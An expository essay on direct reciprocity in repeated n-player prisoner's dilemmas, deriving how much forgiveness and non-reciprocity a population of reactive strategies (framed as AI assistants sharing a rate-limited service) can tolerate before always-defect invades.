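# Generous and non-reciprocal strategies in repeated group games, and how many imperfect cooperators a population of AI agents can tolerate

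## The repeated group game and the strategies that react to it

Direct reciprocity is cooperation that depends on meeting again. An agent gives something up to help others now because they may help it later, and it stops helping if they don't. Biologists and game theorists developed the idea to explain why animals and people help one another when they would gain more by taking without giving. Most of their models have two players. Reciprocity is harder to sustain in larger groups, because an agent that stops cooperating to punish one free rider also hurts everybody else in the group.

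Groups of software agents can run into the same difficulty. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share one rate-limited online service. An assistant can hold back, which keeps the service available to everyone, or consume as much as its user could want. If too many consume aggressively, the service slows down for all of them. The assistants are anonymous to one another and cannot negotiate. They also decide too often and too fast for users to approve each choice, so in practice a user controls only the general rule that the assistant follows.

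Suppose most of the assistants follow the rule "hold back as long as the others do", but some follow it badly. Some keep holding back after others have overused the service, and some occasionally overuse it even though everyone else held back. How much of either failing can the population tolerate before assistants that always overuse the service earn more than the rest and take over?

### A single round

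*Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (Sadhukhan, Shukla and Chakraborty, 2021) studies this question using the n-player prisoner's dilemma. Each of the n members of a group either cooperates, at a cost c, or defects, at no cost. Every cooperator adds b to a common pot, which is split equally among all n members, defectors included. With k cooperators, a defector's payoff is bk/n and a cooperator's is bk/n − c. In the shared service, cooperation is restraint, c is what a user gives up by it, and b is the total improvement in service that one user's restraint brings to everyone.

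The model requires b > c > b/n. The first inequality makes a group of cooperators better off than a group of defectors, since each cooperator earns b − c and each defector among defectors earns 0. The second makes cooperation a loss for the individual: a cooperator gets back only b/n of its own contribution, which is less than the contribution cost. Defecting therefore pays better whatever the others do, and if everyone acts on that, everyone ends up with nothing. This conflict between individual and group is what makes the game a social dilemma. (The general definition in Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, is somewhat looser. It requires that defectors do better than cooperators within a mixed group, which leaves room for games where a single extra cooperator tips the balance for everybody.)

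Two more quantities make the later calculations easier. Let g = b/n be what one act of cooperation gives to each *other* member, and let h = c − b/n be its net cost to the cooperator, after the cooperator's own share of the pot. In a fully cooperating group, each member receives g from each of the n − 1 others and bears h itself, so

b − c = (n − 1)g − h.

With n = 2 this is the donation game, the standard two-player model, in which a player gives up h so that the other player receives g.

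Take b = 3 and c = 2, the values in Sadhukhan and colleagues' first set of calculations. Full cooperation is then worth 1 per member per round in a group of any size, but g and h change a good deal:

| Group size n | g (gain to each other member) | h (net cost to the cooperator) | (n − 1)g − h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 1.85 | 1 |

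In a group of twenty, an agent that cooperates loses almost its whole contribution, and each of the others gains very little. A group of three is easy to work out by hand because g and h are both 1. Each member's payoff is then k, the number of cooperators, minus 2 if that member cooperates.

Willis and colleagues use the same game, with b = 2 and c = 1 in this notation, except that each player also has a fixed endowment in every round. The pot simplifies a real service. In the model, each extra cooperator helps by the same amount, but a real service may start throttling suddenly once use passes some level.

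### Repetition, and rules that react

Nobody has a selfish reason to cooperate in a game played only once. In the repeated game, the same group plays again with probability δ after each round. The expected length of the game is 1/(1 − δ), which is two rounds when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 0.9. The uncertain end matters because if everyone knew which round was the last, they would all defect in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start, as García and van Veelen (2018) explain in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

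A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, and there are far too many of these to examine one by one. Much of the literature therefore keeps to *reactive* strategies, where an agent's chance of cooperating depends only on what the others did in the previous round. The agent's own last move plays no part. For two players, two probabilities are enough to describe such a rule. In the terms that Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use, p is *reciprocity*, the chance of cooperating after the co-player cooperated, and q is *forgiveness*, the chance of cooperating after the co-player defected. Sadhukhan and colleagues also call q generosity, and they call 1 − p, the chance of failing to return cooperation, *non-reciprocity*. Some pairs (p, q) have names:

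- always-defect is (0, 0);
- always-cooperate is (1, 1);
- tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is (1, 0);
- generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) with q somewhere between 0 and 1, so it always returns cooperation and sometimes overlooks a defection.

Wolfe and Plotkin also use the difference p − q, which measures how much an agent's behaviour depends on the other player. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always-cooperate and always-defect. Each strategy also needs a rule for the first move, when there is no earlier round to react to. Here the reciprocating strategies all open with cooperation, and always-defect opens with defection.

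In a group, it is less obvious what an agent should react to, because some of the others may have cooperated while others did not, and the agent has only one move with which to answer them all. Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, count every deterministic rule that responds to the number of cooperators in the last round. Including the choice of first move, a group of size n has 2^(n+2) such rules, which is 32 for a group of three and 4,096 for a group of ten.

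*Evolution of cooperation by reciprocation within structured demes* (Joshi, 1987) proposed a family of strategies within this set. An agent cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least m of the others cooperated in the previous round. A low m gives a lenient version of tit-for-tat. In the strictest version, m = n − 1, and a single defection by anyone else ends an agent's cooperation.

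Sadhukhan and colleagues add p and q to this scheme and keep only the hardest threshold. An agent following their *unanimity rule* cooperates in round one, then cooperates with probability p if every other member cooperated in the previous round and with probability q otherwise. They give two reasons for using the hardest threshold. First, a soft threshold is itself a kind of leniency, so fixing m at its maximum leaves q as the only measure of forgiveness. Second, Joshi showed that softer versions of tit-for-tat cannot keep always-defect out. If a group has one defector and the rest are soft reciprocators, each reciprocator still sees n − 2 others cooperating. This meets its threshold, so it keeps cooperating, and the defector earns more than the reciprocators in every round.

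The unanimity rule also needs very little information. In Willis and colleagues' games, each agent learns only how many members cooperated in the last round, and it can subtract its own move to tell whether all the others did. The main alternative is a *proportional rule*, where the chance of cooperating rises linearly with the share of the others who cooperated. Hilbe and colleagues define tit-for-tat this way. If one of two group-mates cooperated, their version cooperates half the time, while tit-for-tat under the unanimity rule defects.

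### Four rounds by hand

A group of three has members X, Y and Z, with b = 3 and c = 2. If all three cooperate in every round, each earns 1 per round, or 4 over four rounds.

In the first case, Z always defects, X plays strict tit-for-tat, and Y is forgiving, with p = 1 and q = 1/2. Suppose Y happens to forgive in rounds 2 and 4 but not in round 3.

| Round | X (strict) | Y (forgiving) | Z (always-defect) | Payoffs X, Y, Z |
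|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | defect | 0, 0, 2 |
| 2 | defect | cooperate | defect | 1, −1, 1 |
| 3 | defect | defect | defect | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | defect | cooperate | defect | 1, −1, 1 |
| Total | | | | 2, −2, 4 |

If Y had been as strict as X, Z would have earned 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Each time Y forgives, Y loses h = 1 and each of the others gains g = 1. Two such acts raise Z's total to 4, which is what it would have earned by cooperating in a cooperative group. X also gains 2, even though it did not forgive. Forgiveness in a group therefore benefits strict bystanders as well as the player forgiven, who would be the only one to benefit in a two-player game.

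The second case has no free rider. X and Y play strict tit-for-tat. Z never forgives (q = 0) and sometimes fails to return cooperation (p < 1), as it does in round 2.

| Round | X (strict) | Y (strict) | Z (unreliable) | Payoffs X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | cooperate | cooperate | defect | 0, 0, 2 |
| 3 | defect | defect | cooperate | 1, 1, −1 |
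| 4 | defect | defect | defect | 0, 0, 0 |
| Total | | | | 2, 2, 2 |

In round 3, Z cooperates again because X and Y both cooperated in round 2, but X and Y defect in response to Z's lapse. In round 4, two rounds after the lapse, all three defect, because X saw Y defect, Y saw X defect, and Z saw both defect. None of them has q above 0, so none cooperates again. With only two strict players, a single lapse would have led them to take turns defecting, each cooperating every other round.

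Forgiveness raises what defectors earn, but it has no effect in a group where p = 1 and everyone reciprocates, because there is never anything to forgive. Unreliability lowers what reciprocators earn among themselves, even when the group has no defectors. Weighing these two effects against each other determines how large p and how small q must be.

### Spreading, invading and resisting

The game fixes what each strategy earns. What happens to a population then depends on how earnings change the number of agents using each strategy, and the basic assumption is that strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. In biology the copies are offspring. In social settings they come from imitation, and Hilbe and colleagues give a common form of it: an agent with payoff π looks at a randomly chosen other agent with payoff π′, and adopts that agent's strategy with probability

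1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0 an agent copies another half the time, whatever their payoffs. At β = 1 it still copies an equally successful agent half the time, but copies one that earns 2 more about 88 per cent of the time. Willis and colleagues apply this rule to users, who switch to the AI model and general instructions of an acquaintance with a higher payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents instead adjust their own p and q in small steps towards a higher payoff, which can lead a population to a different outcome than copying would.

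A newcomer strategy *invades* if it earns more than the residents while it is still rare, so that its share grows. Residents are *evolutionarily stable* against the newcomer if it earns less than they do when it is rare enough, so that its share shrinks. In a large population that forms groups at random, a very rare defector will have only residents as group-mates, and so will nearly every resident. To check whether always-defect can invade, it is therefore enough to compare what a defector and a resident each earn when all n − 1 of their group-mates are residents.

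When residents play strict tit-for-tat in groups of three, a lone defector earns 2g = 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the other two stop cooperating. A resident grouped with other residents earns 1 in every round, for an expected total of 1/(1 − δ). The residents therefore do better if δ is above 1/2, which means the game lasts more than two rounds on average. For any group size, the condition is (b − c)/(1 − δ) > (n − 1)g. A population of always-defect is also stable, at any δ, because a single tit-for-tat player loses h in the first round and never makes it up. Cooperation may therefore persist once it is common, even where a single cooperating agent could not have established it.

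In a finite population, a strategy that earns less than the others can sometimes take over by luck. Sadhukhan and colleagues therefore set two conditions for residents in a population of N agents. A single always-defect agent must earn less than the residents, and its *fixation probability*, the chance that its copies eventually replace everyone, must be below 1/N, the chance for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage.

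They test only whether a population resists always-defect, which is one test among several. A population can pass this test and still fall, and García and van Veelen describe the standard way this happens. Among tit-for-tat players, always-cooperate earns exactly what the residents earn, because nobody defects and the two strategies therefore behave identically. Its share can grow by chance, and always-defect can then exploit it. In the three-member game with ten expected rounds, a rare defector earns more than the other players once always-cooperate makes up more than four ninths of the population. García and van Veelen report that no strategy in the two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable against every possible newcomer, and Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, also treats cooperation as never fully stable.

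A weaker standard is the Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no single agent could do better by switching to another strategy. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) studies infinitely repeated two-player games, such as the donation game, in which a player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own action and another that depends on the other player's. In these games, a reactive strategy is an equilibrium if neither always-defect nor always-cooperate earns more against it than it earns against itself. The always-defect test is therefore one of two checks needed. The theorem covers only two players, so it does not show that these checks are enough for larger groups under the unanimity rule.

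## Forgiving too much and reciprocating too little between two players

When agents meet in pairs, one inequality gives how much forgiveness and unreliability a population can tolerate before always-defect invades. The calculation for larger groups follows the same steps.

### What counts as a failing

A strategy departs from strict tit-for-tat by forgiving defection with probability q and by failing to reciprocate cooperation with probability 1 − p. The sum of these probabilities, 1 − (p − q), measures how much less the agent's behaviour depends on its partner's than it would under strict tit-for-tat.

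Random error is a separate matter, though it looks similar from outside. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, model it as a small probability ε that a player does the opposite of what it intended. An intended p then becomes

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

and q changes in the same way. Tit-for-tat with one slip in twenty behaves like (0.95, 0.05). Slips therefore give tit-for-tat both failings at once and in equal amounts, whereas a badly chosen rule can have one without the other. The payoffs depend only on the p and q that result. The cause still matters to anyone who wants to correct the agent, because a stricter rule does nothing to stop slips.

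Always-cooperate is the most forgiving strategy. It is hard to detect in a population that is cooperating well, because it behaves differently from tit-for-tat only after a defection.

Exploitation is a property of a pairing, not of one player's p or q. In the donation game, whichever player cooperates less often earns more than its partner. Two agents that both have p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 defect on each other equally often on average, so neither exploits the other, though both earn less than they could have. An always-defecting agent, by contrast, exploits any partner with q above 0 for as long as the game lasts.

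### Deriving the limit

Take two residents with the same p and q, both of which open with cooperation. Let x(t) be the chance that either of them cooperates in round t, so x(1) = 1. Each cooperates next with probability p if the other has just cooperated and with probability q if it has not, which gives

x(t + 1) = p·x(t) + q(1 − x(t)) = q + (p − q)x(t).

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the chance of cooperation starts at 1 and falls to 0.8, 0.68 and 0.61, approaching 0.5. In general it approaches s = q/(1 − p + q), which *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) calls the strategy's cooperativity.

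The game may stop after any round, so what counts is X, the expected number of rounds in which a resident cooperates with another resident. The opening round contributes 1. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), and applying the rule above to all of them gives

X = 1 + δq/(1 − δ) + δ(p − q)X.

Write A for 1 + δq/(1 − δ). Then X = A / (1 − δ(p − q)).

A also has a meaning of its own. Against always-defect, a resident cooperates once at the start and then with probability q in every later round, so A is the expected number of times it gives something to a defector. A rare defector therefore earns gA per game. A resident gains g and loses h equally often when it plays another resident, so it earns (g − h)X. The factor A appears in both payoffs and cancels, and the resident earns more if

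(g − h) / (1 − δ(p − q)) > g,

which rearranges to

**δ(p − q) > h/g.**

In terms of the two failings, non-reciprocity (1 − p) and forgiveness (q), the condition is (1 − p) + q < 1 − h/(δg). Only their sum matters, so an extra 0.1 of forgiveness reduces the margin against defectors by as much as an extra 0.1 of non-reciprocity.

A player that defects on a resident saves h but lowers the resident's chance of cooperating in the next round from p to q. If there is a next round, the player loses g(p − q) on average. This drop from p to q is the only punishment, and lowering p shrinks it as much as raising q by the same amount. Wolfe and Plotkin reach the same threshold for infinitely repeated games, where δ drops out, because a player who cooperates one more time gives up h and gets back g(p − q).

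In the running example, with b = 3 and c = 2, a pair has g = 1.5 and h = 0.5, so h/g = 1/3.

| Continuation probability δ | Expected rounds | Upper limit on (1 − p) + q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.66 |
| approaching 1 | very many | 0.67 |

Residents in a very long game can forgive almost two thirds of defections if they never fail to reciprocate, or fail to return almost two thirds of cooperative acts if they never forgive. Games of ten rounds already allow most of that tolerance. If the game lasts one and a half rounds or less on average, even strict tit-for-tat cannot keep defectors out.

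These limits are wide, but two populations equally far inside them can fare very differently. The next table compares three strategies with p − q = 0.6 in a game expected to last ten rounds.

| Residents (p, q) | Rounds in which a resident cooperates | Resident earns | Rare defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 6.1 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| (0.6, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

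A population can be stable against always-defect even if its residents rarely cooperate. In all three cases a resident earns about 1.45 times as much as a defector, but the unforgiving, unreliable residents in the last row have almost stopped cooperating. They earn only 0.7 more than the defector, while the forgiving residents earn 3.1 more. If players copy each other based on differences in payoff, the forgiving population would get rid of a defector faster.

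### Generous tit-for-tat

With p = 1 the limit becomes q < 1 − h/(δg). Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) derive it for this case in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*. Residents earn g − h in every round, while the defector earns g in the first round and an average of gq in each later one. In a very long game the limit is q = 1 − h/g, and game theorists often use the name generous tit-for-tat only for the strategy with exactly this q. In the running example, a player using it forgives two defections in three.

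The idea came from the study of mistakes. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that any noise, however slight, makes tit-for-tat perform drastically worse. Tit-for-tat with error rate ε has p = 1 − ε and q = ε, so the formula for s gives ε/(2ε) = 1/2. Over a long enough game, the players cooperate only half the time, whether they slip once in ten rounds or once in ten thousand. Molander also showed that some unconditional generosity fixes this without exposing a player to exploitation. If the players intend q = 0.5 and slip once in a hundred moves, they cooperate about 98 per cent of the time.

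Molander's limit holds for any prisoner's dilemma, including those in which the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. By convention, T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives it, the right amount of forgiveness is

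q = min{ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P) }.

Each expression in the brackets limits q so that a different kind of opponent averages less than R per round. Always-defect earns T in a fraction q of rounds and P in the rest, which averages less than R if q < (R − P)/(T − P). The other expression applies to a player that alternates between defecting and cooperating. This player earns T when it defects, because its partner is responding to its cooperation in the previous round. When it cooperates, it earns R if the partner forgives its last defection and S if not. Over two rounds it earns an average total of T + qR + (1 − q)S, which is less than 2R if q < 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

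For the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, the two expressions are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so q = 1/3. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) also uses 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints 25 per cent for these payoffs, which does not follow from its formula. A population with q = 0.4 would keep out always-defect, which would earn 2.6 per round against the residents' 3, but the alternating player would earn 3.1 and invade. In the donation game, T = g, R = g − h, P = 0 and S = −h, so both expressions equal 1 − h/g, and a perfect reciprocator that resists always-defect also resists the alternating player.

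Nowak and Sigmund (1992), in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, asked whether selection would lead to this amount of forgiveness. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, explains that the simulations used Axelrod's payoffs and began with 100 equally common strategies with random p and q. Each strategy then became more or less common according to what it earned. In most runs the population ended up at always-defect. The outcome changed if one of the initial strategies was very close to tit-for-tat. Defectors first wiped out the players they could exploit, and once they had nobody left to exploit, the few surviving reciprocators began to spread. After the defectors were gone, the strategy closest to generous tit-for-tat displaced the strict one, and the population stayed there even when Nowak and Sigmund added 1 per cent of some other strategy. Their results show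 that selection can arrive at about the amount of forgiveness Molander calculated to be safe, but only after a much stricter strategy has replaced the defectors.

All these limits assume that agents compare average payoffs over many games. Glynatsi and colleagues also worked out what happens if agents compare only their last-round payoffs and always copy whoever did better. A resident's last payoff is g − h, and a defector's is g if its partner happened to cooperate and 0 otherwise, so a lucky defector looks more successful than a resident. Cooperation then holds only if q < 1 − 1/(2δ), whatever the values of g and h. In the running example, this lowers the limit for a very long game from 2/3 to 1/2. When h is more than half of g, the last-round limit is the looser of the two, and residents can resist defectors who earn more on average. In simulations with g/h = 3, as in the running example,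 average cooperation was 52 per cent when agents compared average payoffs and 37 per cent when they saw only the last round.

### Losing to better cooperators

For a strategy to be a Nash equilibrium, neither always-defect nor always-cooperate can do better against it than it does against itself. In an infinitely repeated donation game, always-cooperate earns gp − h per round against a reactive strategy (p, q), and always-defect earns gq. Lesigang and colleagues prove that the reactive strategy's payoff against itself is a weighted average of these two payoffs, with the first weighted by how often it cooperates in self-play and the second by how often it defects.

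An average can match the higher of two numbers in only two ways: either all the weight is on the higher one, or the numbers are equal. The reactive equilibria of the donation game therefore fall into three classes:

- **Cooperators:** p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − h/g. They always cooperate with each other, and always-defect does no better. Generous tit-for-tat is the most forgiving member. (Strict tit-for-tat belongs here provided that it opens with cooperation.)
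- **Defectors:** q = 0 and p ≤ h/g. They end up always defecting on each other, and they reciprocate too rarely for cooperation to pay.
- **Equalizers:** p − q = h/g. They may both cooperate and defect among themselves, and every opponent earns the same against them.

The equalizers are the only equilibria in which agents go on mixing cooperation with defection, and they are fragile. Boerlijst and colleagues note that when two players use such strategies, neither gains or loses by switching. LaPorte, Pracher and Pal (2026), in *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity*, point out that a small change in the payoffs or in δ can upset any equilibrium that depends on such indifference. In a donation game with a third, moderately cooperative action, Lesigang and colleagues found that random newcomers invaded equalizers more often than any other class of equilibrium.

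That excludes an agent with p − q comfortably above h/g and p below 1, even though it passes the always-defect test. In a very long game with the running example's payoffs, always-defect earns 0.3 per round against (0.8, 0.2), and always-cooperate earns 0.7. Residents playing (0.8, 0.2) cooperate with each other half the time, so they earn 0.5, which is more than always-defect earns against them but less than always-cooperate does.

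LaPorte and Nowak state the general rule. In the notation used here, a newcomer earns more than the residents if

(p − q − h/g)(s′ − s) > 0,

where p, q and s belong to the residents and s′ is the newcomer's cooperativity. If p − q is above h/g, every strategy more cooperative than the residents can invade, and every less cooperative one fails. The residents keep defectors out because they reward cooperation by more than it costs. But the reward is open to everyone, and residents who fail to reciprocate every time are passing up some of it themselves. Someone who cooperates more than they do collects more. Residents with p = 1 do not have this weakness, because they already cooperate with each other in every round and nobody can cooperate more than that.

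Forgiveness and non-reciprocity weaken a strategy equally against always-defect, but they have different effects under the stricter test. Perfect reciprocators can forgive right up to the limit and remain in equilibrium. Agents that keep defectors out but sometimes fail to reciprocate are not in equilibrium unless they are equalizers.

Being replaced by a more cooperative strategy may not be bad for a population. If (1, 0.4) enters the (0.8, 0.2) population, it earns 0.63 per round while the residents earn 0.5. Once it is common, the residents cannot displace it, and cooperation rises from half the time to always. The danger is that always-cooperate earns even more and spreads faster while it is rare. Among strict tit-for-tat players, always-cooperate can spread only by luck, but in the (0.8, 0.2) population selection favours it until it reaches a two-thirds share. Once its share passes four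 ninths, a rare defector earns more than either always-cooperate or the residents. If the share reaches two thirds, the defector earns 1.1 per round and everyone else earns 0.9, although the original population would have kept the defector out.

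## The limits on forgiveness and unreliability in a group

In pairs, forgiveness and non-reciprocity are equally harmful, and only their sum determines whether always-defect can invade, but neither is true in larger groups. Sadhukhan and colleagues (2021 preprint, published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in 2022) asked how much of each a group can tolerate before defectors take over, and how the two compare.

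In their analysis of very large populations, every resident follows the unanimity rule with the same p and q, and groups of n form at random. As with pairs, it is enough to compare what a defector and a resident each earn when all their group-mates are residents.

### What a defector and a resident earn

In the first round, all n − 1 residents in the defector's group cooperate, and the defector earns b(n − 1)/n. From then on each resident sees at least one defection in every round, namely the defector's, so each cooperates with probability q whatever the other residents do. Over the whole game the defector can expect

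(b(n − 1)/n) × [1 + δq/(1 − δ)].

The expression in square brackets is A from the two-player calculation, the expected number of times a resident gives something to a defector. The reciprocity p does not appear, because no resident is ever in a group where all the others have cooperated.

A resident's payoff among other residents takes more work, because their cooperation can break down and recover. The number of cooperators follows a Markov chain, a process in which the chances for the next round depend only on the current one. There are three cases:

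| Cooperators in the last round | Members who now cooperate with probability p | Members who now cooperate with probability q |
|---|---|---|
| all n | everyone | nobody |
| n − 1 | the one who defected | the other n − 1 |
| n − 2 or fewer | nobody | everyone |

The middle row shows the round after a single lapse, when the member who lapsed is likely to cooperate and the others are likely to stop cooperating.

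With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, full cooperation in a group of three is fairly easy to lose and very hard to restore. After a round in which everyone cooperates, the probability that all three cooperate in the next round is 0.729. After a single defection it is 0.009, and after two or three defections it is 0.001.

One equation holds for any group size. After each round, a resident cooperates with probability q at least, and with an extra p − q if all its group-mates have just cooperated. Let Y be the expected number of rounds in which all of a given resident's group-mates cooperate. The expected number of rounds in which the resident itself cooperates is then

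X = A + δ(p − q)Y.

Each act of cooperation adds b to the pot and costs c, and all residents follow the same rule, so each of them earns (b − c)X on average. The defector earns (n − 1)gA, which is the same as (b − c + h)A. Residents therefore earn more than the defector if

**(b − c) · δ(p − q)Y > hA.**

The left side is what residents gain from rewarding one another, and the right side is what they lose through the cooperation they would give even to a defector.

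In a pair, a resident's only group-mate is another resident, so Y equals X. Both sides of the inequality are then proportional to A, which cancels and leaves the two-player condition δ(p − q) > h/g. With three or more members, Y depends on whether several agents all cooperate in the same round, so A no longer cancels.

### Each failing by itself

Perfect reciprocators (p = 1) cooperate with each other in every round and earn b − c each time. The defector's payoff grows with q, and comparing the two gives

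q < 1 − h/(δ(n − 1)g).

In a very long game, the limit no longer depends on δ, and forgiveness must stay below 1 − h/((n − 1)g). This differs from the two-player limit only because a defector can collect g from each of n − 1 forgiving agents instead of from one.

Agents that never forgive (q = 0) but sometimes fail to reciprocate need a separate calculation. Take a very long game with n of at least 3, and suppose that everyone has just cooperated. Let V be the number of rounds in which a member can expect to cooperate from here on, counting the round just played. It has four parts:

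- The round just played contributes 1.
- With probability p^n everyone cooperates again and the count restarts, which contributes p^n·V.
- If somebody lapses, other members may still have cooperated in that round. This contributes p − p^n.
- If exactly one member lapsed, that member may cooperate once more in the round after, having seen the others cooperate. This contributes p^n(1 − p).

After that nobody cooperates again. Adding the parts and solving for V gives

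V = (1 + p − p^(n+1)) / (1 − p^n).

The defector earns b(n − 1)/n in the first round and nothing later. Residents earn (b − c)V over the whole game, so they do better if

(1 + p − p^(n+1)) / (1 − p^n) > b(n − 1) / (n(b − c)).

(The formula does not cover pairs, because two unforgiving players take turns cooperating after a lapse and stop for good only if there is another.)

Sadhukhan and colleagues found these boundaries numerically. The figures below come from solving the two conditions directly, using their model's payoffs with b = 3 and c = 2 and a very long game. The last column gives the chance that at least one member lapses straight after a fully cooperative round, when each member is as unreliable as the limit allows.

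| Group size n | Largest q (with p = 1) | Largest 1 − p (with q = 0) | Chance that somebody lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.53 |

As a group grows from two agents to twenty, the limit on forgiveness falls by about half, while the limit on non-reciprocity falls to about an eighteenth of its value. Perfect reciprocators can still forgive one defection in three, however large the group becomes. For unforgiving agents at these payoffs, the limit on non-reciprocity keeps falling toward zero. In a large group of n agents it is roughly 0.7/n, or about one failure in 140 for a group of a hundred.

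Shorter games lower all of these numbers somewhat. With ten expected rounds, a group of three can tolerate forgiveness up to 0.44 or non-reciprocity up to 0.31, and a group of twenty can tolerate forgiveness up to 0.28 or non-reciprocity up to 0.03. Group size hardly affects strict tit-for-tat, which has neither failing. It needs games that last more than 1.5 rounds on average in pairs and more than 2.85 in groups of twenty, and three rounds are enough for a group of any size. So at these payoffs, large groups are harder for agents that reciprocate well but imperfectly than for agents that reciprocate perfectly.

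This is because the two failings do harm at different times. Forgiveness does not reduce perfect reciprocators' payoffs until a defector arrives, and then the defector's gain is limited by the size of the pot, which does not grow with n. Non-reciprocity can disrupt cooperation in any round, even without a defector, and under the unanimity rule any of the n members can cause a breakdown. Agents with p = 0.95 and q = 0 can expect about seven rounds of full cooperation in a group of three, but only about one and a half in a group of twenty, because the chance that all members return cooperation is then 0.95^20, or 36 per cent.

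*Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* explains that agents in groups of three or more cannot retaliate against defectors alone. Their retaliation also hits cooperators, who respond as they would to any other defection, so the breakdown in cooperation spreads.

A small change to the game separates this effect from the changing cost of cooperation. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, use an n-player prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator's benefit b goes only to the other members, so the cooperator's net cost is c in a group of any size. Under the unanimity rule with b = 3 and c = 2, perfect reciprocators can forgive a third of defections whether the group has two members or twenty. Unforgiving agents can fail to reciprocate a third of the time in pairs, 18 per cent in threes and 3 per cent in groups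 of twenty. The limit on forgiveness therefore tightens in the original game only because the cooperator's share of its own contribution shrinks as the group grows. The limit on unreliability falls mostly because more agents have to act together.

Larger groups also make cooperation more fragile when agents can use a much wider range of strategies. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, study the same pot-sharing game, repeated indefinitely, with strategies that can respond to every player's moves, including the agent's own, over several past rounds. They call a cooperative strategy robust if no strategy that fails to sustain cooperation can invade it. To check their formulas, they drew a million cooperative and a million defecting strategies at random and tested them against 100,000 random newcomers. As groups grew, the share of cooperative strategies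 that were robust fell relative to the share of defecting strategies that were. They trace this to the gain from switching to defection, c − b/n, called h here. When the population is much larger than the group, cooperative strategies that punish defection strongly enough can be robust at any group size, but evolution is less likely to reach them in larger groups.

### Both failings at once

Real agents are likely to have some of each failing, and the table of separate limits is a poor guide to their combined effect. The next table shows what a resident and a rare defector each earn over a whole game in a group of three with b = 3 and c = 2, for four kinds of resident and two expected game lengths.

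| Residents (p, q) | 10 rounds: resident | 10 rounds: defector | 100 rounds: resident | 100 rounds: defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 10.0 | 5.6 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| (0.9, 0) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 4.2 | 3.8 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 29.1 | 41.6 |

In a ten-round game, residents who forgive 20 per cent of defections beat the defector comfortably, and so do residents who fail to return 10 per cent of cooperation. Residents who do both lose to the defector, even though each rate is less than half of what the group could tolerate if it were the only failing. In pairs, all four kinds of resident would keep defectors out at both game lengths.

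In the third row, residents with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 resist defectors in a game of ten rounds but lose to them in a game of a hundred. This differs from games between pairs, where a longer game never hurts the residents because it leaves more time to punish a defection. In this group of three, residents resist defectors only if the game lasts more than about 3.4 rounds and less than about 20.

The residents' advantage comes from the opening rounds, when everyone in an all-resident group cooperates and a defector's group does not. At p = 0.9 this lasts only a few rounds. After cooperation breaks down, residents in both kinds of group cooperate with probability q in most rounds. In each such round, a member of an all-resident group earns (b − c)q, while a defector earns (n − 1)gq, which is hq more. With h = 1 and q = 0.1, the defector gains 0.1 on the residents per round, and given enough rounds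 it overtakes them.

If q is exactly 0, nobody gives the defector anything after the first round, so it can never catch up. This is why the limit on non-reciprocity for unforgiving agents looks fairly loose in small groups, even when the game is very long. But q = 0 is a special case. In an endless game with three or more members, defectors can invade at any fixed p below 1 if q is above 0 but small enough, because the residents forgive often enough to benefit a defector but too rarely to restore cooperation among themselves.

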